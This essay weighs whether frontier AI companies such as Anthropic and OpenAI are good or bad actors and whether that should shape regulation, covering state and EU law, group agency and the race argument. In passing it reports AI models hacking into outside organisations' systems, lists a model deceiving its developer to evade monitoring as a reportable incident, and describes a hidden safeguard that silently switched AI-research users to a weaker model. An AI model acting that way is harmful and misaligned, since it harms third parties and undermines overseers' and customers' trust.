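# Are AI companies good or bad actors, and does it matter for regulating them?

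## The companies, the proposed rules and the two questions

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, draft a contract and discuss a blood test without being specially designed for any of those tasks. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and xAI (Grok). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) repeats a Reuters list of the American companies with the most advanced models. That list includes only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the law firm Davis Polk, California and New York laws both count a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10²⁶ elementary calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and they impose their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

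Arguments about regulating these companies often turn into arguments about whether the people who run them mean well, and whether they would give up money or a lead over rivals to avoid hurting someone. The companies publicly argue, roughly, that AI will bring enormous benefits in medicine, science and everyday work, and that since somebody is going to build it, it should be built by people who take the dangers seriously. Anthropic also points to its legal structure. It is a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and a trust run by outsiders with no financial stake in the company can over time appoint a majority of its board.

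### From a published plan to a halt

Proposals for regulating such companies range from very light to very heavy, and someone who is "for regulation" could support anything in that range. A voluntary commitment is lighter than any of them, since it is a safety promise that a company can change without legal penalty. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Anthropic first published the policy in September 2023 and revised it in February 2026, and didn't need permission to do either. It now also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers some of the same ground but exists to satisfy California's law and other legal requirements. The state can fine Anthropic for departing from the compliance framework, while departing from the voluntary policy mainly risks the company's reputation.

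That framework is an example of a compulsory safety plan, the mildest kind of regulation. The company decides most of the content, including which abilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions to take. The law requires it to write the plan down, publish it, follow it and justify any material change. A company that follows a weak plan has probably broken no law, though one that misdescribes what it is doing may have. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends starting with such plans, arguing that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

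Incident reporting makes the company tell the government when something goes wrong. California allows 15 days. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, or 24 if somebody's life is in imminent danger. Much hangs on what counts as an incident, and on this New York's criteria match California's, as Davis Polk explains. The list has four items:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or theft of or tampering with them, if death or injury results;
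- loss of control over a model, again with death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk that turns into actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or at least $1 billion in damage;
- a model that deceives its developer, outside a test of deception, to get around controls or monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

That high bar probably explains a gap that Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. When OpenAI's models hacked into outside systems in the summer of 2026, California's law did not apply. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls that a mistake.

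Independent testing goes a step further. People whom the developer neither employs nor controls examine the model, so the government no longer relies on the company's own account. Companies already allow some of this voluntarily, and Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the research group METR among its outside evaluators. Legal requirements are newer, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the first state law to require a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028. The developer hires the auditor, then has 30 days from receiving the report to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the statute and whether its internal controls work, not whether the model has dangerous abilities. The EU comes closer to independent testing, since its AI Office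 can demand access to a model and evaluate it.

Licensing requires a company to get an official's approval before releasing a model, whereas the rules described so far let it release what it likes and answer for it afterwards. Neither the EU nor any American state requires licensing for frontier models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme for national security assessments and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

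Under a veto system, a company can release a model unless the government blocks it. The EU has a similar power: under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and a provider that ignores the request risks a fine. Senate negotiators have been discussing an American version, under which companies could contest a veto in federal court. It is debatable whether a veto restricts companies more than a license requirement does, because a lenient licensing office might trouble them less than a government that used its veto freely.

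The strictest option is a halt, under which nobody trains more capable models for a fixed time or until some condition is met. No American state has enacted one, and neither has Congress or the EU. The closest current proposal is California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, described in White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. State Senator Josh Becker presented the bill on December 7, 2026, and it includes limits on developers' use of computing resources. Such limits would slow some development without ending it.

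### The law in late 2026

The European Union has the most extensive law in force. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of new general-purpose models since August 2025, and on August 2, 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor (2026) sets out. The office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organizations' systems, and the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December, according to unnamed insiders cited in Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), a Chinese news report. A July amendment, however, delayed the Act's main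 rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, and the law is mostly state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026 and was the first of its kind, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's law take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois's requirements for safety plans and audits don't start until 2028.

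California caps fines at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois cap them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The European cap for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million.

The state laws may not last in their present form, because federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. For example, a draft bill that two members of the House released in June 2026 would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Somebody who favors strict rules could reasonably oppose a federal bill like that because it would block state laws, and somebody who dislikes rules could support it for the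 same reason.

### What should follow, and what does

If the head of a frontier AI company were found to have lied about a safety test, two questions would arise. The first is whether the lie is a good reason for stricter law, which depends on what regulation is for and has to be answered by argument. The second is whether the lie will lead to stricter law. That depends on whether voters hear of it, whether they care and whether legislators respond, so only evidence about voters and legislators can answer it. A person might think that executives' honesty has no bearing on how to regulate a dangerous technology, and still expect a scandal to get more bills passed than white papers would.

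Confusing the two questions leads to bad arguments in both directions. A poll in which most people distrust AI companies does not show that the companies deserve distrust, or that a given rule is wise. A sound argument that the companies' character shouldn't matter for regulation does not show that it has no political effect.

Distinguishing trust from trustworthiness helps to keep the two questions apart. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on someone's goodwill and competence. A regulator who accepts a company's test results without rerunning the tests trusts the company. Trustworthiness is deserving that reliance, whether or not anyone gives it. If a rerun would have confirmed the results, the company was trustworthy on that occasion, even if the regulator suspected it all along. Whether a company's character should affect policy depends mostly on trustworthiness, while the public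 influences policy through its trust. The lawyer Goli Mahdavi says in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) that public trust in AI has eroded "perhaps to an all-time low". That describes the public's attitude, and the companies could be better or worse than their reputation.

Legislators rarely know whether AI companies are good or bad actors, and some laws allow for that. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, argues that under SB 53 the state trusts the companies to design their own precautions, largely because they hold much of the technical expertise, but gives public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. This trust is provisional and based more on the companies' competence than on their goodwill.

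### Four positions

People who think badly of the AI companies disagree about whether new rules are needed, and so do people who think well of them. Among the critics, Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode AI Action, compares the companies' pursuit of self-improving AI to Russian roulette and wants "serious laws in time". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in October 2023 of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to suit themselves, and he opposed regulating AI research. Among company leaders, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that making companies get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for America's lead. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants governments to define the limits of safe development in law.

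| | Regulate more | Do not regulate more |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies broadly good** | Suleyman: governments "will need to define the safe frontier" in law in 2027 (Newsweek) | Altman, to the Senate in May 2025: compulsory approval before release would be disastrous |
| **Companies broadly bad** | Revanur: developers are playing Russian roulette, and people need laws to protect them (Newsweek) | LeCun, on X and in interviews in October 2023: the leading labs want rules that serve themselves, and regulating research would do harm |

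Some of these people fit the table only loosely. Suleyman and Altman are in the top row because each runs an AI business and presumably thinks well of it, though neither was judging the industry. LeCun worked for a frontier company himself, so his complaint was about rivals. Revanur alleges recklessness, which is compatible with good intentions.

Even so, the table is enough to show that a person's verdict on the companies doesn't determine which policy they support, and Altman's own history also shows this. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later he was warning against compulsory approval, and it seems unlikely that his opinion of OpenAI had changed in between. Critics who share a verdict can also differ on policy. Safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster both signed the MisAnthropic Statement of November 2026,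 which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

People in the same row usually disagree because of some further belief. Some expect many more externalities, meaning harms that fall on people outside the decision that caused them. The break-ins of 2026 are a small example, since OpenAI decided to run the tests and the intrusion happened on somebody else's systems. Anyone who expects many more harms of that sort has a reason to want binding rules, however decent the people at OpenAI may be. Others expect officials to write the rules badly, or to let the largest companies write them, which gives them a reason to resist new rules even if they think the companies are bad actors.

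## What it means to call a company good or bad

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, whose job is to scrutinize AI companies, publicly asked what Anthropic even was and listed nine complaints. They included deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked strangers, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with his own list, which included the company's support for SB 53, its very strict filters against work on biological weapons, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and its recent contribution of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through both lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

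The two men mostly agree about the facts. Amodei called the computing deals ordinary business, and he accepted that the company could have handled the letter and the bill better. They disagree about what the facts add up to, partly because "good company" can mean at least five things:

- intentions: what the leaders are trying to bring about;
- conduct: what the company actually does, for example whether it tells the truth and keeps its word when that costs money;
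- competence: whether it can do what it sets out to do, such as keeping a model contained;
- net effects: whether the world is better off than it would have been without the company;
- governance: whether the ownership, the board and the internal rules would keep the company on course after the people in charge had left.

Calvin's complaint about computing power is mainly about effects, since more computing power means faster progress. His complaint about the letter is about conduct. In the letter, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration for the hacking and denied that the model had bad goals, so it was admitting to a lapse of competence to rule out something more alarming. Amodei's list is mostly evidence about intentions, because people who don't care about safety rarely give up much for it. That evidence isn't conclusive, and Amodei himself pointed out that a suspicious reader could find an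 ulterior motive behind every item.

### Three hard cases

A company's leaders might sincerely fear what they are building and publish their test results, including the embarrassing ones, yet still lose control of a model that spreads to other people's servers and does a lot of damage. Their intentions and honesty would be good, but the effects would be bad. Whether they were incompetent would depend on whether a better-run company would have caught the problem, which can't be determined from the damage alone. The owners of the servers would have no reason to care how sincere the leaders were, but an official deciding whether to believe the company's next incident report would have good reason to care.

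A company's leaders might want only money, but test thoroughly and report problems early because their lawyers have convinced them that one catastrophe would ruin the firm. Judged by conduct, competence and effects, this company could be as good as any in the industry. But its caution depends on the lawsuits its leaders expect. They have no reason to prevent a harm spread so thinly that nobody would bother to sue. The same goes for a harm so large that the company could never pay for it, since bankruptcy costs the owners the same whether the damage is ten times the company's value or a thousand times. So intentions matter mainly as a guide to what the leaders would do where the law gives them no reason to be careful.

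Finally, an honest company's founders may retire or lose a boardroom fight. What people knew about the founders' intentions then no longer applies to the people in charge, and the company's record becomes weaker evidence of how it will behave. The staff, the procedures and whatever the founders managed to write into the company's charter carry over. Owners can change too. Anthropic has filed papers with the US securities regulator to sell shares to the public, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a $1 trillion public company that is losing some of the allies who helped build it. Anthropic's outside trust, which has the power to appoint most of the board, exists for this sort of situation. It is hard to know how the trust would fare in a serious dispute with shareholders.

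Accounts of real companies show similar splits. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) explains why he quit Anthropic after leading one of its research infrastructure teams. He thinks the company hires altruistic people, and he is confident that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But he finds it hard to justify the company's net impact, because he believes it has sped up the AI race and made cooperation with rivals and with China harder. His evidence for these effects is his own judgment, formed partly in hundreds of conversations after he left. In *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) suggests how good intentions might contribute to tougher conduct. In his account, Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively and to challenge the US government.

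A company's character, meaning its lasting dispositions, covers its intentions and how it acts, especially when doing right is expensive. Governance is part of this because good dispositions that disappear when one executive leaves weren't really the company's. Competence and net effects are separate from character. A company of excellent character can be bad at containing its models, and it can leave the world worse off without making any mistake that anyone could have spotted at the time.

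### Whether a company can have a character at all

"Anthropic is honest" and "Meta is reckless" can be literally about the companies, and not just the people who work there, only if a company can have intentions. The American philosopher Peter French gave the classic argument that it can in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). French argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of posts and levels of authority and a set of rules for recognizing when a decision counts as the corporation's own. For example, a decision might count if the board votes for it in line with established policy. Suppose three directors vote to delay a product. One wants to please a friend, another is tired and wants to go home, and the third thinks the product is dangerous. If the vote follows the procedure and fits a policy of not selling dangerous products, then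 the company has delayed the product for safety reasons, even though only one director had that reason. French concluded that people can hold a corporation morally accountable in its own right because it can act intentionally.

Critics replied that real decisions seldom follow the official organization chart. The bigger worry is that French may have shown only that we can describe a company as if it had intentions. Lawyers have done this for centuries without supposing that companies have minds.

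Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) has a stronger argument, because it is based on a problem that any group has to solve when it makes decisions for reasons. Suppose an AI company's policy is to release a model only if the testing was thorough and the safeguards work. Its three board members all accept the policy and vote honestly.

| | Was the testing thorough? | Do the safeguards work? | Should we release? |
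|---|---|---|---|
| **Director A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Director B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the board's aren't, since by majority vote it holds that the testing was thorough, that the safeguards work, that these two conditions are enough for release, and that it shouldn't release the model. The board can resolve the inconsistency in two ways. If it votes only on whether to release, it holds the model back but can't explain why, because a majority rejects each possible reason. If it votes on the two conditions and applies the policy that meeting both is enough, it releases a model that two of its three members think it should hold back.

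The problem first came up in discussions of courts. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) describes three judges who must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if somebody forced the defendant to confess. One judge finds only the first fault, another finds only the second, and the last finds neither. A majority therefore wants a retrial, although only one judge finds each fault. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) describes a starker case, in which three employees consider a pay sacrifice. A majority accepts each criterion for making it, but all three oppose it.

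List and Pettit conclude that nobody can work out what a group thinks just by counting its members' views. Two boards whose members hold the same views could reach opposite decisions because one votes on the reasons for a decision and the other votes on the decision itself. A board that wants to stay consistent from year to year, so that regulators and customers can rely on what it says, sometimes has to stand by a position that most of its members would reject. List and Pettit infer that such a group is an agent in its own right, and that anyone who wants to predict it, argue with it or hold it to account has to deal with it as a group.

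Some philosophers still think that only individuals can be responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* traces their view to Max Weber and H. D. Lewis, and divides it into the claims that groups can't form intentions and that groups can't be blameworthy. In the board example, they would ask who chose the voting procedure, and why B and C said nothing when they saw what it would lead to. The three directors set up the rule and could have dropped it that afternoon. If the release goes badly, blaming "the company" may let the directors off, and any fine will fall largely on shareholders who took no part in the decision.

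This seems to me the wrong place to look for a winner.

We can predict how a company will behave without deciding who deserves blame, though punishment may well depend on that. A company has hiring habits, pay schemes, voting rules and past decisions that new employees learn to imitate, and these keep its behavior fairly regular even as people come and go. An individualist can accept this as shorthand for how people in those jobs tend to act. Company character in this modest sense is enough for asking whether an official should rely on a company's word.

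A company can also be worse than the people in it. Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic three years earlier, writes in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026) that many individuals there pursue the good wholeheartedly. But he describes the organization as built to accumulate power on the condition that it is seen as good. He argues that large organizations lack the internal coherence to aim at anything as complicated as the actual good, while thousands of people can coordinate on a phrase like "we are the good guys". The essay is one former insider's interpretation, and he subtitles it an attempt to "narrativize", but the mechanism is plausible and doesn't require any employee to be cynical.

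### Better than its rivals, or good enough

Vendrov says the people at Anthropic want to avoid looking like the bad guys, or at least to look no worse than Sam Altman. Looking no worse than Altman is a comparative standard, so how demanding it is depends on how Altman behaves.

A comparative verdict ranks a company against others, while an absolute verdict measures it against a standard for what is good enough. For example, the most careful surgeon in a hospital where nobody washes their hands is still dangerous. Mowshowitz applies both kinds of verdict to Anthropic when he calls its safety culture "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate)". He thinks a company can be the best available option and still be "insufficient to meet the moment".

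For Mowshowitz, the absolute verdict depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. If the task is difficult but mostly takes operational excellence and people who care, Anthropic looks good, because its people care and it could fix its operations. If it takes much more than that, things look grim for every company, including Anthropic. Two people could therefore agree on everything Anthropic has done and on its rank among its rivals, yet reach opposite absolute verdicts because they disagree about this technical question.

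The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), which announced the MisAnthropic Statement, judges Anthropic in absolute terms. It accuses the company of recklessly trying to build AI that recursively improves itself by designing its own more capable successors. That accusation could be true even if OpenAI is worse, so proving that Anthropic is unsafe wouldn't give a customer any reason to switch to OpenAI.

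Which kind of verdict matters depends on the decision. An engineer with three job offers needs a comparison, as does a customer or a government department that has to buy a model. A legislature deciding on a minimum standard needs to know whether the companies' precautions are good enough, and it can't determine that from one company being ahead of the rest. Comparative verdicts can also improve without the company doing anything. If every rival became more careless, Anthropic would be further ahead, although nobody would be safer.

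### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

The commonest moral defence of the safety-minded companies starts from a comparison. It usually takes up one sentence, but it needs four premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI at about the same time whether or not we take part.
2. The people who would build it without us are less careful than we are.
3. Our taking part makes the outcome safer, because we displace those people or get them to behave better.
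4. It is permissible to build something dangerous if the outcome is better than if we had refused.

If all four are true, the company may build it.

The first premise is hard to deny in late 2026, when OpenAI and Google would carry on if Anthropic closed. It was less certain when Anthropic was a handful of people deciding whether to start a company. It is also less straightforward when several companies rely on it at once. If each of three companies keeps going only because the other two would, each is partly responsible for the inevitability it cites.

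There is some support for the second premise. CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous critic of Anthropic's strategy, grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned than OpenAI's in ordinary ways. But companies that each believe they are the most careful can't all be right, and Zarkesh points out that the belief is convenient for whoever holds it. Anthropic justifies pushing ahead partly by its distrust of other developers, so thinking better of Altman would make its own speed harder to excuse. Zarkesh says he didn't see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left. A company that relies on this defence is therefore a poor judge of whether its rivals are trustworthy, though its distrust may still be justified.

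The third premise is the most doubtful, because a company that joins the race doesn't remove any competitors and may make them speed up. In at least one mathematical model of such a race, extra competitors can make disaster more likely. Amodei accepts part of this, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He denies that his strategy is to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. His "Race to the Top" works by example and by competition for staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He isn't a neutral witness, but CA23, who thinks the strategy deeply flawed, agrees that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Nobody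 seems to have a good way of weighing those improvements against the acceleration.

### George the chemist

The fourth premise belongs to moral philosophy, and the best-known challenge to it comes from Bernard Williams's *Against Utilitarianism* (1973). Williams describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George objects because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that the laboratory will be there whether or not George takes the job, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without such scruples, who will probably push the research along with more zeal.

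Utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, implies that George should take the job, because his family gains and the weapons research goes more slowly. Williams points out that utilitarianism makes this choice obviously right, but he thinks many people will doubt that it is right at all. In his view, the theory leaves no room for the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do. *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College, calls the doctrine that Williams rejects "negative responsibility." Under this doctrine, George is answerable for the zealous chemist's work as though it were his own. Williams connects this with integrity, in the sense of living by the commitments that make up one's life.

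A utilitarian can reply that George is being squeamish, and is putting his own integrity ahead of the people the weapons might kill. That reply gets stronger as the stakes rise. Somebody who thought that joining an AI company would cut the chance of human extinction might find it self-indulgent to stay out on grounds of integrity. The companies also have a better defense than George would have if he took the job. He objects to the whole purpose of his laboratory, whereas Amodei expects AI to do enormous good in medicine and in reducing poverty. Amodei isn't betraying a commitment by building it, or at least not as plainly as George would be.

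In other respects George has the better excuse. The laboratory has only one post, so if he takes it the zealot can't, and the third premise is true because Williams wrote the story that way. Anthropic's founders didn't take a job away from OpenAI. George is also a private person, and Williams says George's choice is unlikely to set a precedent for anyone. A frontier AI company sets precedents constantly, and Amodei's strategy depends on other companies copying it. Rivals that can copy Anthropic's safety practices can also copy its argument that somebody worse would do it anyway.

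### The duty to change the circumstances

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves open what George, or Amodei, ought to do. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written under the pseudonym So8res (2026), he says he isn't confident whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everybody's life because you would do it more safely than the competition. But he argues that anyone who does so takes on "an even greater responsibility" to do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

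The argument is effective because it uses the defence's own premises. If a company builds dangerous AI only because a race forces it to, then the race is a disaster by the company's own account, and the company should want to end the race more than win it. If it shows no interest in ending the race, its claim that it had no choice is hard to believe. Soares thinks that Anthropic's leaders fail this test. One of his examples is a television interview in September 2026 in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject to whether a researcher who had recently resigned was really criticizing Anthropic. Politicians won't stop the race unless somebody tells them plainly how dangerous it is, and few people are better placed to do that than Amodei. But one evasive answer is weak evidence about a whole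 career, especially when a critic has picked it out.

The best reply is that a company gains the power to change the race by staying in it. Governments listen to companies that build the leading models, and rivals copy companies that take their customers and recruits. CA23 concedes that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. On this view, Amodei is already doing much of what Soares demands. Later in November he proposed legislation that would require outside audits, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and impose some control over the pace of the whole field. He also announced voluntary steps in the same direction. Zarkesh, despite his doubts, credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including delaying its next big training run.

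In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives a further reason not to leave the race. He favors working for a global pause, but wants a backup plan in which companies that care about alignment (getting AI to do what its designers intend) build up a lead, then stop and use the time it gives them to do safety research with the help of very advanced models. A company that has already quit would have no lead to use. CA23 doubts that the plan would provide much time, and expects Anthropic's lead to be under a month.

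This reply works against anyone who thinks the duty to change the circumstances is simply a duty to quit. It works less well against Soares, who asked for everything in the company's power. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind. There are also options between quitting and racing. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, by the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), describes one in which a leading company stops its frontier training, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and starts again if nobody follows. The company would lose some of its lead, but it would also test the first premise by finding out whether its rivals were as determined to carry on as it had assumed. Irving admits this would be difficult because the company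 would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others were following, and companies don't usually act on evidence like that.

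## What the companies' record shows

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest thing the AI industry has to a report card. Twice a year, the institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, grades how responsibly the leading AI companies behave. For the summer 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3 from public documents and a questionnaire that five of them answered. The index's 37 indicators include whether a company tests how much its model helps people do dangerous things, and how it treats whistleblowers. Seven outside experts weighted the indicators as they saw fit and graded each company from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

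The table gives the overall results, with scores out of roughly 4, and the grades in four of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers what a company is doing to prevent far more advanced AI from causing a catastrophe.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Information sharing | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ (2.66) | B | B+ | B- | D+ |
| **OpenAI** | C (2.28) | C | B- | C | D+ |
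| **Google DeepMind** | C (2.01) | C- | B- | C | D |
| **Meta** | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | D- | F |
| **Z.ai** | D- (0.88) | F | D | C- | F |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- (0.87) | D- | D | C- | F |
| **xAI** | F (0.65) | F | D | F | F |
| **DeepSeek** | F (0.47) | F | D- | D- | F |
| **Mistral** | F (0.33) | F | D- | F | F |

The companies differ so much that a single verdict on all of them is hard to defend. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, and no procedure there for deciding whether to release a model that crosses a danger threshold. The three companies that failed are American, Chinese and French. Mistral, the French company, came last despite the EU's AI Act, though the AI Office couldn't yet enforce the Act with fines when the institute collected its evidence.

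The highest grade was a C+, so even the leading companies do badly by an absolute standard. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, and David Krueger, one of the seven graders, both later signed the MisAnthropic Statement against the top-ranked company.

Mistral received an F for both existential safety and current harms, and its leaders' views on the risks of frontier AI could explain only the first. According to the reviewers, the leaders downplay those risks and sometimes dismiss them. If they are right, a company with no plan for controlling superintelligence isn't careless, and the panel has marked down a disagreement as if it were negligence. For current harms, though, the panel looked at things like performance on ordinary safety benchmarks and user privacy.

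Another problem is that the index depends heavily on what companies publish. The four companies that didn't answer the questionnaire finished in the last four places. Careless companies may be less likely to answer, but not answering also directly lowers a company's score, because answering the institute's survey is one of the indicators. Another indicator is endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the panel agreed or a couple of harsh graders lowered a company's score. The gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is clearly meaningless, but the gap between Anthropic and xAI is probably too large for any of these problems to explain.

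The grades mostly cover conduct and governance. They provide little evidence about what people at these companies want, or whether the world would be better off without the companies.

### Keeping promises

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A revision that month removed the commitment. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors continued, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic now promises transparency and says it will match its rivals' safety efforts, which would require little of it if those rivals did little.

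A unilateral promise to pause matters only if rivals press ahead, since nobody needs one when everybody is stopping anyway. Anthropic could have foreseen that rivals might do so when it made the promise in 2023. Kaplan may be right that a lone pause would achieve little, but the episode is still fairly strong evidence that the company's voluntary commitments can fail when keeping them would mean falling behind. In its favor, Anthropic changed the policy openly and gave a reason, which is better than quietly ignoring the promise.

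Heidy Khlaaf interpreted the change more harshly in comments published by the AI Now Institute. She called it "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business" and said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served it. She also thinks the company's policies always paid too much attention to distant catastrophes and too little to ordinary errors and misuse, so she presumably wouldn't have been satisfied with the old version. She could be right about the motive, but Kaplan's explanation fits the change just as well.

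The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. When four companies with quite different leaders loosen much the same promise, the most likely cause is something they share. The obvious candidate is race pressure, the incentive to cut caution because a slower company loses ground to its rivals. Later in the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause too. All three made this conditional on other companies, in China as well as the United States, stopping at the same time under terms that outsiders could verify, and none offered to stop first.

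Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also all moved from banning military uses of their models to seeking defense partnerships. These reversals show that a company can drop a published prohibition within a couple of years, which matters to anyone relying on one that is still in force. They don't show that the companies are bad, because people who think democracies need the best available weapons will consider the change an improvement.

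### Telling the truth

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications" with it. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Bret Taylor, the chair of the board that replaced hers, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and found that it wasn't about product safety, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. Taylor's reply doesn't settle the directors' complaint that Altman hadn't been candid with them. The question of Altman's honesty came up again in a New Yorker report in April 2026.

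Some of the people who worked with Altman had reached a similar view earlier. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and weren't trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei played a part. As founders of a rival company, they aren't impartial, but they knew Altman well and gave up senior jobs at a leading laboratory.

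When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it included a safeguard that customers couldn't see. If an AI researcher used Fable 5 to help build another AI system, a less capable model would take over, according to Fortune (2026). After complaints, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible. There is a safety argument for limiting help with frontier development, and a commercial one, because competitors are among those who lose the help. Neither justifies hiding the switch from paying customers. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed instead that the company with the best model promise not to use it for frontier work but let everyone else do so.

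Amodei's handling of a resignation is a smaller case with clearer facts. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) at Anthropic, quit on September 9, 2026. He named both Anthropic and OpenAI, and City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes him as saying, "Neither company is acting responsibly." In the Anderson Cooper interview later that month, Amodei insisted that Coxon wasn't primarily expressing concerns about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed that account almost immediately, as Nate Soares (writing as So8res) pointed out. Amodei may have sincerely misread him, and "primarily" allows that Coxon had some concerns about Anthropic. Still, someone who saw only the interview would have got the wrong idea about why Coxon left.

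### One resignation and one agreement

Coxon's posts reached millions of readers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He was worried about recursive self-improvement, which he expected to produce superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk over the following days, which grew when the heads of frontier companies themselves called for a slowdown.

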